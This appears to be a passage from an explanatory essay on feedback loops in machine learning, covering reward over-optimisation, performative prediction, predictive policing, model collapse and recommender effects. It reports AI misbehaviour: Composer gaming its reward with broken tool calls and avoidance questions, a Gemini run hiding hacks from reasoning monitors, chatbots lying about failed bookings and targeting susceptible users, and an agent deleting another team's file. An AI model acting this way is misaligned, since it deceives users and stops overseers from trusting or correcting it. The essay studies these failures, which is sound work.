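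To measure how far optimisation has moved a model, researchers use the *KL divergence*. It is the average, over the new model's outputs, of the logarithm of how much more likely the new model makes them than the original did. Picking the best of n answers gives a divergence of at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 for n = 100. With d as the square root of the divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the true score from picking the best of n followed

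$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where α reflects how well the proxy works at first and β how quickly it fails. The score peaks at d = α/2β and is back to zero at twice that distance. Twice the distance is four times the divergence, so if the peak came at 100 candidates, the formula would put the complete loss of the gain at about 5 million. Gao and colleagues fitted it to results for up to 1,000 candidates and then correctly predicted those for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve with a logarithm in it.

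Independent normal errors can't produce a peak, so Gao and colleagues attribute it mostly to a change in the kind of answer being scored. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and optimisation will then produce answers far longer than any in the data.

The current measurements come from Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, who asked how the amount of feedback changes the picture. A model with 70 billion parameters stood in for people, and the proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion. The researchers trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons between two answers, then used them to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. Their theory puts a ceiling on the true gain:

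$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here σ is the spread of true values among answers, K is the limit on divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of N normal draws is only about σ√(2 log N) above the average.

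The experimental results fit the predicted shape well. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, a curve in log M explained 99.0%, and a straight line in M explained 57.1%. More feedback therefore raises the gain, but slowly. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by about 40%. The formula also suggests that K, which sets how far the model may move, should grow with the logarithm of the data, so doubling the number of comparisons justifies raising K by only 0.7. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested this with human ratings or with a model trained by reinforcement learning.

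Not every imperfect proxy produces a rise and then a fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites work on choosing among finished answers that found steady improvement, immediate decline, or decline followed by recovery, depending on the proxy. In the model in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), the deciding factor is the optimiser's ability. A capable enough agent that pursues a proxy specified with a modest amount of information does worse than one that ignores the proxy, while a less capable agent can still gain from the same amount of information. If that is right, the same reward may work today and fail with a stronger model.

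### Reward hacking in a live product

*Reward hacking* means scoring well on the objective in a way its designers did not want. A hack acts like one of the enormous errors above because any output containing it scores highly regardless of quality. With best-of-n selection, the search has to find the hack again for each prompt, but a learning loop makes whatever scored well more likely in the next cycle. If a hack starts out in one response in 1,000 and each cycle multiplies its odds by 1.5, it will be in about half of responses after 17 cycles. At Composer's pace of one version every five hours, that would take three and a half days.

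Jackson and colleagues describe two hacks that Composer learned from real use. In one, Cursor's training pipeline originally threw away every example that contained an invalid call to a tool, such as a file reader. Composer began making broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, and so avoided the negative reward.

Suppose success earns 1 and failure −1. Attempting a task with a 20% chance of success then earns −0.6 on average, while a broken call earns no reward or penalty because the example is dropped from training. Broken calls can become more common without ever being rewarded, because each penalty makes a proper attempt less likely and shifts probability to the model's other options, including broken calls. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

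In the other hack, Composer learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky. Part of the reward depended on the quality of the code it wrote, so it couldn't lose points for code it didn't write. Users sometimes want a clarifying question, but nothing in the reward would eventually make asking worse than editing, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward.

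Composer's questions resemble the missing answers in the legal model. Sahoo and Shenk prove that a model rewarded for surface features can do best by never committing to an answer, if withholding one isn't penalised and doesn't affect those features. Cursor's Tab also gets zero reward for showing no suggestion, which works as intended because the programmer just keeps typing. But someone who asks an agent for code is still waiting for it when the agent replies with a question.

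Models vary widely in how often they hack. The security company Gray Swan gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and counts the runs in which they cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a large file that another team was using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts Gemini 4 Neon, a Google model from November 2026, at 8.0%. Heavy reward hacking is evidently avoidable, at least on tests like these. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them and turn this measure into a target too.

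### How goblins spread through ChatGPT

A small flaw in one reward can also affect behaviour well outside the situations where the reward applies. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one case. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in metaphors. The increase didn't seem alarming until GPT-5.4, when mentions of the creatures became much more common.

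ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Its responses mentioned goblins at about 78 times the rate of those in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained this personality with a reward meant to encourage a playful style. In 76.2% of the datasets in an audit, that reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without those words.

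OpenAI applied the reward only when the model had instructions to be nerdy. Yet during training, mentions also rose without those instructions, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI describes a feedback loop behind the spread. The reward favoured playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins, so the model produced more of them. Some of its answers then became examples for supervised training, which made the habit stronger. OpenAI later found many goblins and gremlins in the supervised training data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

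People started the training of each new model, so the loop was not self-sustaining. But none of them had asked for goblins, and once the habit was in the training data, it no longer depended on the reward that had started it. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data. GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did without the Nerdy personality. For the coding tool Codex, OpenAI resorted to a written instruction, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, that the model must not talk about goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant.

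OpenAI found the cause by comparing outputs after the fact. In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* introduced a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. This framework could replace some of those comparisons.

### A penalty on the model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch hacks. In a small Google training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses the run, which did not contribute to any product, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results.

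During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks rose in proportion to those features, then for every 100 hacks at the start, about 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, about 46 of them unmentioned.

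In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. The penalty is therefore probably why the model stopped mentioning hacking, though this comparison comes from one small run. Written reasoning is a useful proxy for what a model is doing as long as no reward depends on it. When the penalty did depend on the reasoning, the easiest way to avoid it was to leave out the words that revealed the hacking.

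### Learning to manipulate the most susceptible users

When the proxy is a user's rating, a system can raise its score by influencing the user. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot with safety training whose behaviour was almost entirely harmless. In each cycle, the current version talked to the users, who gave a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and training then made well-rated replies more likely.

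The experiment had four settings. In one, users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool failed without their seeing it. The chatbot learned to claim that it had made the booking. In another, users described an urge to do something harmful, such as returning to drugs, and liked being encouraged, so the chatbot learned to encourage them. In the third, it learned to give advice that left out the risks of harmful actions, and in the fourth, to agree strongly with any political opinion. It learned these behaviours in only a few cycles.

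Most real people would not approve of a chatbot urging them to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues made only some of the users in the drug setting susceptible. Even when these were just 2% of all users, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background and gave harmful advice only to them. Average ratings would hardly show this, because raising approval among 2% of users from 50% to 100% would raise overall approval by only one percentage point.

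Williams and colleagues tried to prevent this in two ways.

- They mixed ordinary safety examples into every cycle, up to 75% of the training data. The harmful behaviour hardly decreased, but the model did better on standard safety tests.
- They had another language model veto harmful conversations before training, in four versions. This often helped, but none of the versions was clearly best. In the booking setting the vetoes stopped the lies, and the chatbot instead learned to talk people out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather.

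Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change in the trained models. When 2% of users were susceptible, the tests showed no difference from the original model. Reading the model's reasoning didn't help much either, because the model almost always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good.

The main weakness is that language models played the users. The researchers designed the simulated users' feedback to reward bad behaviour, and they acknowledge that it was unrealistic in one setting. The experiments show what a training procedure does with such feedback, but not how many real people give it. For evidence from real people, Williams and colleagues cite a study from the same period by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead their raters on factual and coding questions. Later, in April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a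 GPT-4o update because it flattered users. The company had trained it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### Are real users harder to fool than a simulator?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, since every step from data collection to reward is a possible target, but they argue that it also makes hacks harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulator just gets a higher score, whereas real users have work to do and are "less forgiving", so each hack becomes a kind of bug report. They write that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition.

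That last sentence is true only because of its first half. In the booking experiment, users wanted a ticket but rated the conversation, and a lie improved the rating. In the drug experiment, users could see everything and still approved. Code can have a third problem, a bug that surfaces only weeks after the user accepts the code. An unforgiving user doesn't prevent any of these problems, because the user sees nothing to object to when giving the rating.

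Composer's hacks only partly support Cursor's argument. The pipeline discarded the examples with broken tool calls, so they had no effect on the update, however much they annoyed users. Engineers noticed the avoided edits by watching a separate statistic. People fixed both problems by rewriting the reward, and further training on the old reward would have made them worse.

Still, live use has observers that a simulator lacks. Complaints that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar prompted OpenAI's first look at its verbal habits, including the goblins, which no test had flagged. The argument is strongest for failures that users quickly notice and dislike, such as code that won't run. Even then, the complaint has to reach someone who can change the reward. In the goblin case, OpenAI removed the personality behind the habit about four months after first investigating it.

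### Remedies and their costs

**Several signals.** Averaging different measures cancels some of their errors. In the example with 100 candidates, the winner's true value is 1.77 when it is chosen by one measure and 2.24 when it is chosen by the average of four equally good measures with independent errors. If half of each measure's error variance is common to all four, the second figure falls to 1.97. Reward models trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes, and Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work in which combining them reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Every extra signal costs money to collect or compute, and someone has to decide how much weight each one gets.

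**Limits on change.** Engineers often lower the reward as the model's KL divergence from a version whose behaviour they know increases, which keeps the model close to that version. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, this penalty worked much like stopping training early. It prevented some of the decline in the true score, but did not give a higher true score for the same amount of change. A tight limit also prevents some real improvement.

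With heavy-tailed errors, the limit can fail altogether. In the earlier example, one answer in a billion has an error above 1,000. A model that gives such answers one time in a hundred raises its average score by about 15 but diverges from the original by only about 0.15, less than the 0.19 from picking the better of two answers. Picking the best of a fixed number of answers is safer in this respect because it can't make a one-in-a-billion answer common. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that this method avoids the severe form of the failure for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards.

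In a loop that runs for months, limiting how far each update moves the model from the previous version doesn't limit the total change. If every update moves the model by 0.1 on the scale of d and the distances add up, as Gao and colleagues assume, 100 updates move it by 10. Limiting the distance from a fixed original version prevents this, but it also stops the system from following real changes in what users need.

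**Fresh feedback.** A new reward model trained on the current model's answers can correct the old one's mistakes on answers it had never seen. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds βd log k to the true score. Going from one round to ten therefore adds as much as going from ten to a hundred. Extra rounds don't fix errors that recur in every round, such as those raters make because they can't see that a booking failed.

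**Corrected rewards.** Cursor's repairs were direct and apparently effective, but each addressed only one hack, after the model had already learned it. GPT-5.5 shows that a habit can outlast the reward behind it. A correction can also make the problem harder to see, as when the vetoes replaced lies about bookings with discouragement. For the legal model, Sahoo and Shenk recommend making the reward depend on whether the model answers, and ideally on whether the answer is right. It is easy to check that the model answered, but checking that the answer is right requires known correct answers, and developers mostly turn to proxies when they don't have them.

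## Performativity: when a model changes the data it learns from next

When a video platform's model predicts that people will watch a video for a long time, the platform shows it more prominently, and people then watch it for longer. A navigation app that forecasts a clear road sends drivers onto it, and the road fills up. In both cases, the next version of the model learns from data that the current version helped to create.

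*Performativity* is this influence of a deployed model on the data later used to judge or train it. The idea is old in economics and the social sciences, and *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave it a mathematical form for machine learning. The video forecast is *self-fulfilling*, because acting on it helps make it true, while the traffic forecast is *self-defeating*. Performative drift depends on which model is in use, unlike drift from outside causes, which would happen with any model.

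Hospitals have both kinds of forecast. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes a model that predicts which patients will soon return to hospital after going home. A high score can lead to extra care that keeps the patient well, which makes the prediction look like a false alarm in the records. Another model predicts death. A high score can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and when the patient then dies, the prediction looks correct.

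### A retraining rule with one feedback number

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, reduces the video case to a short formula. Suppose the average time people spend on a video is

$$\text{watch time} = s + \beta f$$

Here f is the platform's current prediction, and s is the *stable signal*, the part that doesn't depend on the model, such as the video's quality. The number β is the extra watch time that each predicted minute causes. It is positive for self-fulfilling predictions and negative for self-defeating ones.

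Retraining looks for the new prediction a that best fits the watch times people produced under the old prediction f. Hardt adds a penalty δa², which pulls predictions towards zero and whose strength δ the engineers choose. Apart from a constant, the quantity to minimise is

$$(a - s - \beta f)^2 + \delta a^2$$

Its slope is 2(a − s − βf) + 2δa. Setting the slope to zero gives the retraining rule:

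$$f_{\text{next}} = \frac{s + \beta f}{1 + \delta}$$

With a signal of 1 minute and a first prediction of 0, the predictions develop as follows.

| Retraining round | β = 0.5, δ = 0 | β = 1.2, δ = 0 | β = 1.2, δ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3.64 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 25.96 | 1.24 |
| Eventually | 2 | Runs away | 1.25 |

Each round multiplies the distance from the settling point by β/(1 + δ), so the predictions settle whenever β lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. With β = −0.5 and no penalty, the predictions go 1, 0.5, 0.75 and approach 0.67 from alternating sides, as a traffic forecast might. The rule applies only over the range in which β stays constant, and a real β of 1.2 would have to fall at some point because nobody can watch a video for more than 24 hours a day.

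The penalty makes retraining stable but the predictions less accurate. Once the prediction settles at 1.25 minutes, people actually watch for 1 + 1.2 × 1.25 = 2.5 minutes, twice as long as predicted, and further retraining never closes the gap. This may not matter to a platform that only needs a ranking. The prediction for a video with a signal of 2 settles at 2.5, so that video stays ahead of the one with a signal of 1. Hardt proves that for any positive β, retraining with a large enough penalty recovers the relative sizes of the stable signals. He argues that if a click depends 90% on a video's placement and 10% on its quality, the ranking will eventually reflect quality.

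That conclusion requires β to be the same for every video. Hardt also shows that when β differs, the ranking can be wrong. Suppose video A has a signal of 1 and a β of 1.2. Video B is better, with a signal of 1.5, but gains less from promotion, with a β of 0.5. With δ = 1, A settles at 1.25 and B at 1.0, so the worse video stays on top.

Two rounds of retraining are enough to calculate β, because each change in the prediction is β/(1 + δ) times the previous change. With the penalty, the predictions in the table rise by 0.5 and then by 0.3. The ratio is 0.6, and multiplying it by 1 + δ = 2 gives a β of 1.2. Engineers could measure a model's influence on its own data this way without waiting for the predictions to settle. But the method works only if the signal and β stay the same between rounds. If β is 0.5, δ is 0 and the signal rises from 1 to 1.3 between the two rounds, the predictions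 go 0, 1, 1.8, and the calculation gives a β of 0.8 instead of 0.5.

### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues had already proved a more general result for models with many parameters. A *stable point* is a model that retraining on the data it gives rise to leaves unchanged. Retraining converges to a single stable point if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{L}$$

- ε is the *sensitivity*, the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the parameters.
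- γ is the least curvature of the loss. A high γ means that the loss rises steeply on either side of its minimum, so the data pin down the best model firmly.
- L limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change. (Perdomo and colleagues call it β.)

The condition requires the model's effect on the data to be weak compared with how firmly the data determine the next model. For the video without a penalty, γ and L are both 2, and ε is the absolute value of β, so β must lie between −1 and 1, which agrees with the retraining rule. Hardt shows that a loop can still settle when the model's influence is strong, provided that engineers restrain the predictions and some part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model.

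*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that retraining is not guaranteed to converge if the loss lacks the required curvature or smoothness, or if the data respond too strongly to the model. An example by Perdomo and colleagues can be applied to traffic on a road. Suppose that when an app puts the chance of a jam below 50%, everyone uses the road and it jams. Otherwise, everyone avoids it and it stays clear. After a jam, retraining produces a forecast of 100%. The road then stays clear, so the next forecast is 0%, and the cycle repeats forever, with every forecast wrong. The forecast with the lowest squared error is a constant 50%, which is also always wrong, but by 50 percentage points instead of 100.

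Neural networks don't have the required curvature. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves that retraining can still converge, under a different assumption about how the data change in response to the model.

### A stable model can be a bad one

An *optimal point* is the model with the lowest loss when each model is tested on the data it produces. A stable model meets a weaker standard, since it only has to outperform other models on the data it produced itself. Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction.

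Suppose a model predicts that a viewer will finish a video with probability 0.5 + θ, and the true probability is 0.7 + 0.2θ, because a higher prediction leads to better placement.

| | θ | Prediction | True probability | Average squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable point | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal point | 0.33 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The stable model predicts the probability exactly. The optimal model predicts a probability that is too extreme, but its error is lower because the prediction pushes viewers' behavior a little closer to certainty, which makes it easier to predict. A model can therefore achieve a low loss by changing people's behavior as well as by predicting it accurately.

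A stable point can even be the worst model available. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which the data consist of a single number z that the model's parameter θ influences. With z = 0.8θ and a loss of ½θ² − θz, starting at θ = 1 gives z = 0.8 and a loss of −0.30. The best parameter for z = 0.8 is θ = 0.8, which lowers the loss to −0.32, so retraining seems to help. But once θ = 0.8 is in use, z falls to 0.64 and the loss rises to −0.19. Each round of retraining lowers the loss on the old data but raises it once the data respond to the new model, and θ approaches the stable point at 0, where the loss is at its maximum of 0.

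Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal points lie within a certain distance of each other. In Miller and colleagues' example, that distance is at least as large as the whole range of allowed models, so the guarantee rules out nothing. Miller and colleagues recommend estimating how the data respond to the model, then minimising the loss with that response included. This requires more knowledge than plain retraining, which needs only the latest data.

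Neither kind of point has to be good for the people affected. A bank that charges high interest to applicants it considers risky can cause some of the defaults it predicted, and retraining on those defaults confirms the original scores. Fybish and Susnjak's mortality model could likewise reach perfect accuracy by causing the outcomes it predicts.

### Patrols that produce the records that direct patrols

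In *predictive policing*, software uses records of past crime to decide where officers should go. The officers then record the crime they find there. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of balls, red for crimes recorded in area A and black for crimes recorded in area B. Each day, someone draws a ball, sends the patrol to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officers find a crime, that person adds another ball of the same colour.

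Suppose first that both areas have the same crime rate. The long-run split of patrols then depends on early chance. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split from 0% to 100% is equally likely, so one city might end up sending 90% of its patrols to A and another only 20%.

If an officer's visit uncovers a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% in B, B should get 52% of the patrols. In the urn model, B eventually gets all of them, because more visits to B produce more records from B, which produce more visits. The model doesn't correct for the fact that officers can't record crime where they didn't go.

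"Eventually" can be a very long time, though. If A and B each started with one ball and chance played no part, B would have about 2,000 balls when A had 1,000, and about 4 million when A had 1 million. With rates this close, early luck would affect a real city long before the one-point difference did.

Patrols concentrate in one area faster when the areas differ more and when old records expire. Ensign and colleagues ran the urn with estimates of drug use in Oakland, California, and gave each ball a 1% chance of being removed each day. They paired the area with the most records with the runner-up. The top area should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but its share moved towards 100% over 1,000 simulated days.

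Crimes that residents report enter the records regardless of where police patrol, so they work like Hardt's stable signal. If reports and officers' discoveries count equally, the busiest area's long-run share under Ensign and colleagues' formula is about 60%, when the correct share is 56.7%. That error is much smaller, but the result assumes that people in both areas report crime equally reliably.

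Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction. If 90% of patrols go to A, the software should ignore 90% of the crimes that officers discover there and only 10% of those they discover in B, so that the heavier discarding offsets the heavier patrolling. They tested this on a simulation of PredPol, a commercial program that treats crimes like earthquakes, with aftershocks nearby. The shares varied widely from one simulated year to the next without the correction, but fluctuated around the right values with it.

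All of this assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they record more offences in one neighbourhood than in another with the same amount of crime, the correction preserves the bias. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, cites an investigation that found PredPol disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods. The finding shows that predictions were skewed in real use, but records that were already skewed before the software arrived could have caused that skew without a runaway loop.

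### Training on text that models wrote

Language models' output can also end up in later models' training data, as happened with ChatGPT's goblins. If generated text replaces human text round after round, it may damage the later models, a problem called *model collapse*.

When models train on text written by earlier models, rare words and facts tend to disappear first. Suppose a word makes up one in 1,000 words of human text, and a new model trains on 1,000 words from the old one. There is a 37% chance that the word won't appear in that sample. If it doesn't, and the new model reproduces the frequencies in its sample, it will never write the word, and no later model that trains only on its output can get the word back. Real training sets are far larger, but they also contain much rarer facts and phrases. Common words survive, so the text can still look fluent while its variety shrinks.

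Keeping the original human text in the training data prevents this particular loss, because the rare word stays in the collection. New human text helps as well. Hardt describes its effect with a version of the retraining rule. Let P* be the probabilities of the next word in human text, P_t those of the model after round t, and λ the share of generated text in the next training set. Then

$$P_{t+1} - P^* = \lambda\,(P_t - P^*)$$

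If 90% of the text is generated, each round still removes a tenth of the model's remaining error, so 35% of the original error is left after ten rounds. The error still goes to zero if the share of human text shrinks slowly over time, as in 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. If the share shrinks faster, as in 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error levels off at half its original size.

Developers who keep all the generated text from earlier rounds reduce error much more slowly, because old errors stay in the collection. If 10% of the text added each round is human-written, the remaining error only halves between round 10 and about round 10,000.

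Hardt's formula assumes unlimited data and perfect training, which limits its use for explaining collapse. If λ is 1, meaning there is no new human text, the formula predicts that the model will stay exactly as it is. The rare word disappears only because real samples are finite. A simple extension accounts for this: if each round also adds a new error of at most e, the total error can't exceed e/(1 − λ) in the long run. With 10% human text, that limit is ten times the maximum error added in a single round, and with no human text there is no limit. A small supply of human text therefore keeps the error bounded, but the bound may still be too high to be acceptable.

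Researchers disagree about how dangerous it is to train models on generated data. In Hardt's account of the literature, Shumailov and colleagues and Alemohammad and colleagues (both 2024) found that models repeatedly trained on such data can lose variety or otherwise degenerate. Bertrand and colleagues and Gerstgrasser and colleagues (also both 2024) found that fresh or accumulated real data can stabilise the process, and Hardt's own result supports them. The findings are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about the data. The risk is much lower for a developer who keeps human text and adds more than for one who discards it.

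It is still disputed which of these developers the real ones resemble. Real developers can't always tell human text from generated text, so they may not know λ. People may also pick up chatbots' phrasing, which would make new human text depend on the models and weaken Hardt's stable signal. Selection also matters, since it let AlphaZero improve using only its own games and, in the goblin case, made an odd habit more common, which copying alone would not have done.

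### What recommenders do to their users

Some of the best evidence on performativity in a live product comes from a campaign to get people to sleep. In spring 2022, a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users had 28 celebrities record videos telling viewers that it was late. For one week, between 1 and 5 a.m., the recommender gave these videos a higher score for a random group of users. Each user's boost ended once one of the videos had appeared in their feed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compared 100,000 users from this group with 100,000 outside it.

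During the campaign, late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. In the eighth week after it ended, late-night use was still 3.6% higher than in the comparison group. The gain in total use lasted about six weeks.

Luo and colleagues attribute the lasting effect to what the recommender learned. It had been showing some users less celebrity content than they would have watched, so it had little data on their interest. The campaign forced it to show them more, and when they watched, it adjusted their feeds. Over the following eight weeks, gaming videos made up a 3.9% larger share of the feed than in the comparison group, and videos about books a 2.4% smaller one.

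The random assignment makes it very likely that the campaign caused the extra use, but the reason is less certain. The share of celebrity entertainment itself rose by only 0.6% in those eight weeks, far less than gaming. People who stay up later may watch more gaming videos anyway, so some of the change in the feeds could be a result of the late hours rather than their cause. The experiment had no third group with a frozen recommender, which would have helped to separate these two possibilities.

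Users' political views can shift as well. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned active American users of X to an algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks. Moving from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased engagement and shifted opinions in a conservative direction. According to a blog post of the same name, users became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. The experiment found no significant change in which party users identified with.

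Earlier experiments on Meta's platforms had switched the algorithm off and found no political effects. The X experiment suggests a reason. The algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after switching it off. According to a press release on the study of nearly 5,000 users (Nature Asia, *Social sciences*, 2026), the effects on opinion also persisted after users returned to the chronological feed. Removing a model doesn't necessarily undo its effects, because people may have changed their behaviour in the meantime.

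A recommender can also provoke behaviour that is a misleading signal of what users want. *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* (Petrova, 2026) reports research finding that X's feed favours posts that conflict with users' stated values. The researchers suggest that users reply to such posts to argue with them. If the algorithm counts an angry reply as engagement, it will show the user more such posts, which will draw further angry replies.

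*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports controlled experiments with rankings that updated as participants used them. A ranking that combined personalisation with a reward for engagement made the audience more polarised than a neutral one did. The experiments did not run on a live platform, but they tested the feedback loop itself, while the X experiment compared two existing feeds.

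Experiments that assign individual users to different feeds can miss another effect. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people who post learn from the ranking which messages spread, which gradually changes what is available to everyone. If that is right, users with a chronological feed also read posts written with the algorithm in mind, so comparing them with users of the ranked feed would understate the algorithm's total influence. This is an argument about what such experiments can detect, and measuring the effect would require comparing whole platforms or communities.

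### Gaining by changing the users

A news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by predicting better or by making its audience more predictable, for instance by driving away readers with varied tastes. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied when a training procedure will exploit the second method. They use *auto-induced distributional shift* to mean a change that the algorithm itself causes in the data. Such a change can be welcome, as when a collision alarm makes its own warnings false by preventing crashes.

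The answer depends on the training procedure as well as the objective. In their simplest test, a program predicts two random numbers that average zero. If both have a variance of 1, predicting zero for both gives an average total squared error of 2 per round. But whenever the program predicts more than 0.5 for one of the numbers, the other is exactly zero in the next round. Always predicting just over 0.5 for the first number adds about 0.25 to its average squared error and removes the error of 1 on the second, so the total falls to about 1.25.

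Ordinary gradient descent doesn't produce this trick, because each update lowers the error of the current round and distorting the prediction raises it. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called *population-based training*, which trains many copies of the program side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with duplicates of the best fifth. A copy that happened to distort its predictions earlier now has an easier task and a lower error, so the outer loop duplicates it. With large populations, the programs often ended up using the trick, although nobody had changed the objective.

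An outer loop isn't always necessary. In another test, a program plays a game against its own previous move. A selfish move earns half a point more now but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. A program that learns only from the current round's reward should always be selfish, but *Q-learning*, a common method that estimates the value of each move from experience, kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. The program usually repeated its last move, so it tended to cooperate in rounds where its earlier cooperation had already raised the reward. As a result, it overestimated the value of cooperating. Cooperation is harmless in this game, but designers who rely on a program to ignore the future could be wrong about what it will do.

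Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Seeing an article raises a reader's interest in similar articles, and readers who like what they see come back more often. The outer loop made predictions accurate sooner than ordinary training did, but it also moved readers' interests further and changed the audience faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience was typically a single type of reader. Below 60% accuracy, the outer loop changed readers less than ordinary training did, so only the more accurate recommenders exploited the changes in readers.

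The simulation assumes that recommenders can change their readers, so it can't show how much real recommenders change theirs. Luo and colleagues' experiment doesn't settle this either, because viewing can rise by the same amount whether a recommender discovers an existing taste or creates a new one.

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues tried *context swapping*, which repeatedly moves the learners between separate copies of the environment. If a learner makes its audience more predictable, the next learner to work with that audience gets the benefit. This worked well in the two small tests but not in the news simulation.

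Companies also run outer loops when they test several versions of a product and keep the one with the best results. If a music service compares two recommenders by listening time over several months, it may pick one that found better songs or one that made listeners more habitual. A very short test gives less weight to slow changes in listeners, but it also misses slow benefits and harms. To tell better songs from changed habits, the service could then give both groups the same recommender, using no listening data from the test, and check whether the groups still behave differently.

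## Human direction: does setting the goal mean directing the outcome?

A music service that keeps whichever recommender earns more listening time has chosen the goal. It hasn't chosen between better songs and more habitual listeners, since either can win the test. A common argument nevertheless concludes that people stay in charge of such systems:

1. A learning system works only towards its objective.
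2. People set the objective.
3. So people direct what results.

Norbert Wiener and Arthur Samuel argued about this in the journal *Science* in 1960. Wiener was the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Samuel had written a program that learned to play checkers (draughts).

### Wiener against Samuel

In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Samuel reported that a program could learn in 8 or 10 hours of play to beat the person who wrote it. He supplied the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features that might matter. He didn't know how much each feature should count, or even whether it should count for or against a player.

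Suppose such a program scores a position as 3 points per extra piece plus 1 point per extra available move. A move that wins a piece but loses four available moves then scores 3 − 4 = −1, and the program avoids it. If the program learns from experience to raise the weight of a piece to 5, the same move scores 5 − 4 = 1, and the program may play it, even though no person set the new weight or chose the move.

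In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) used programs of this kind to argue against the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. He granted that the list of features was fixed, but argued that a program that beats its maker has escaped the maker's "completely effective control".

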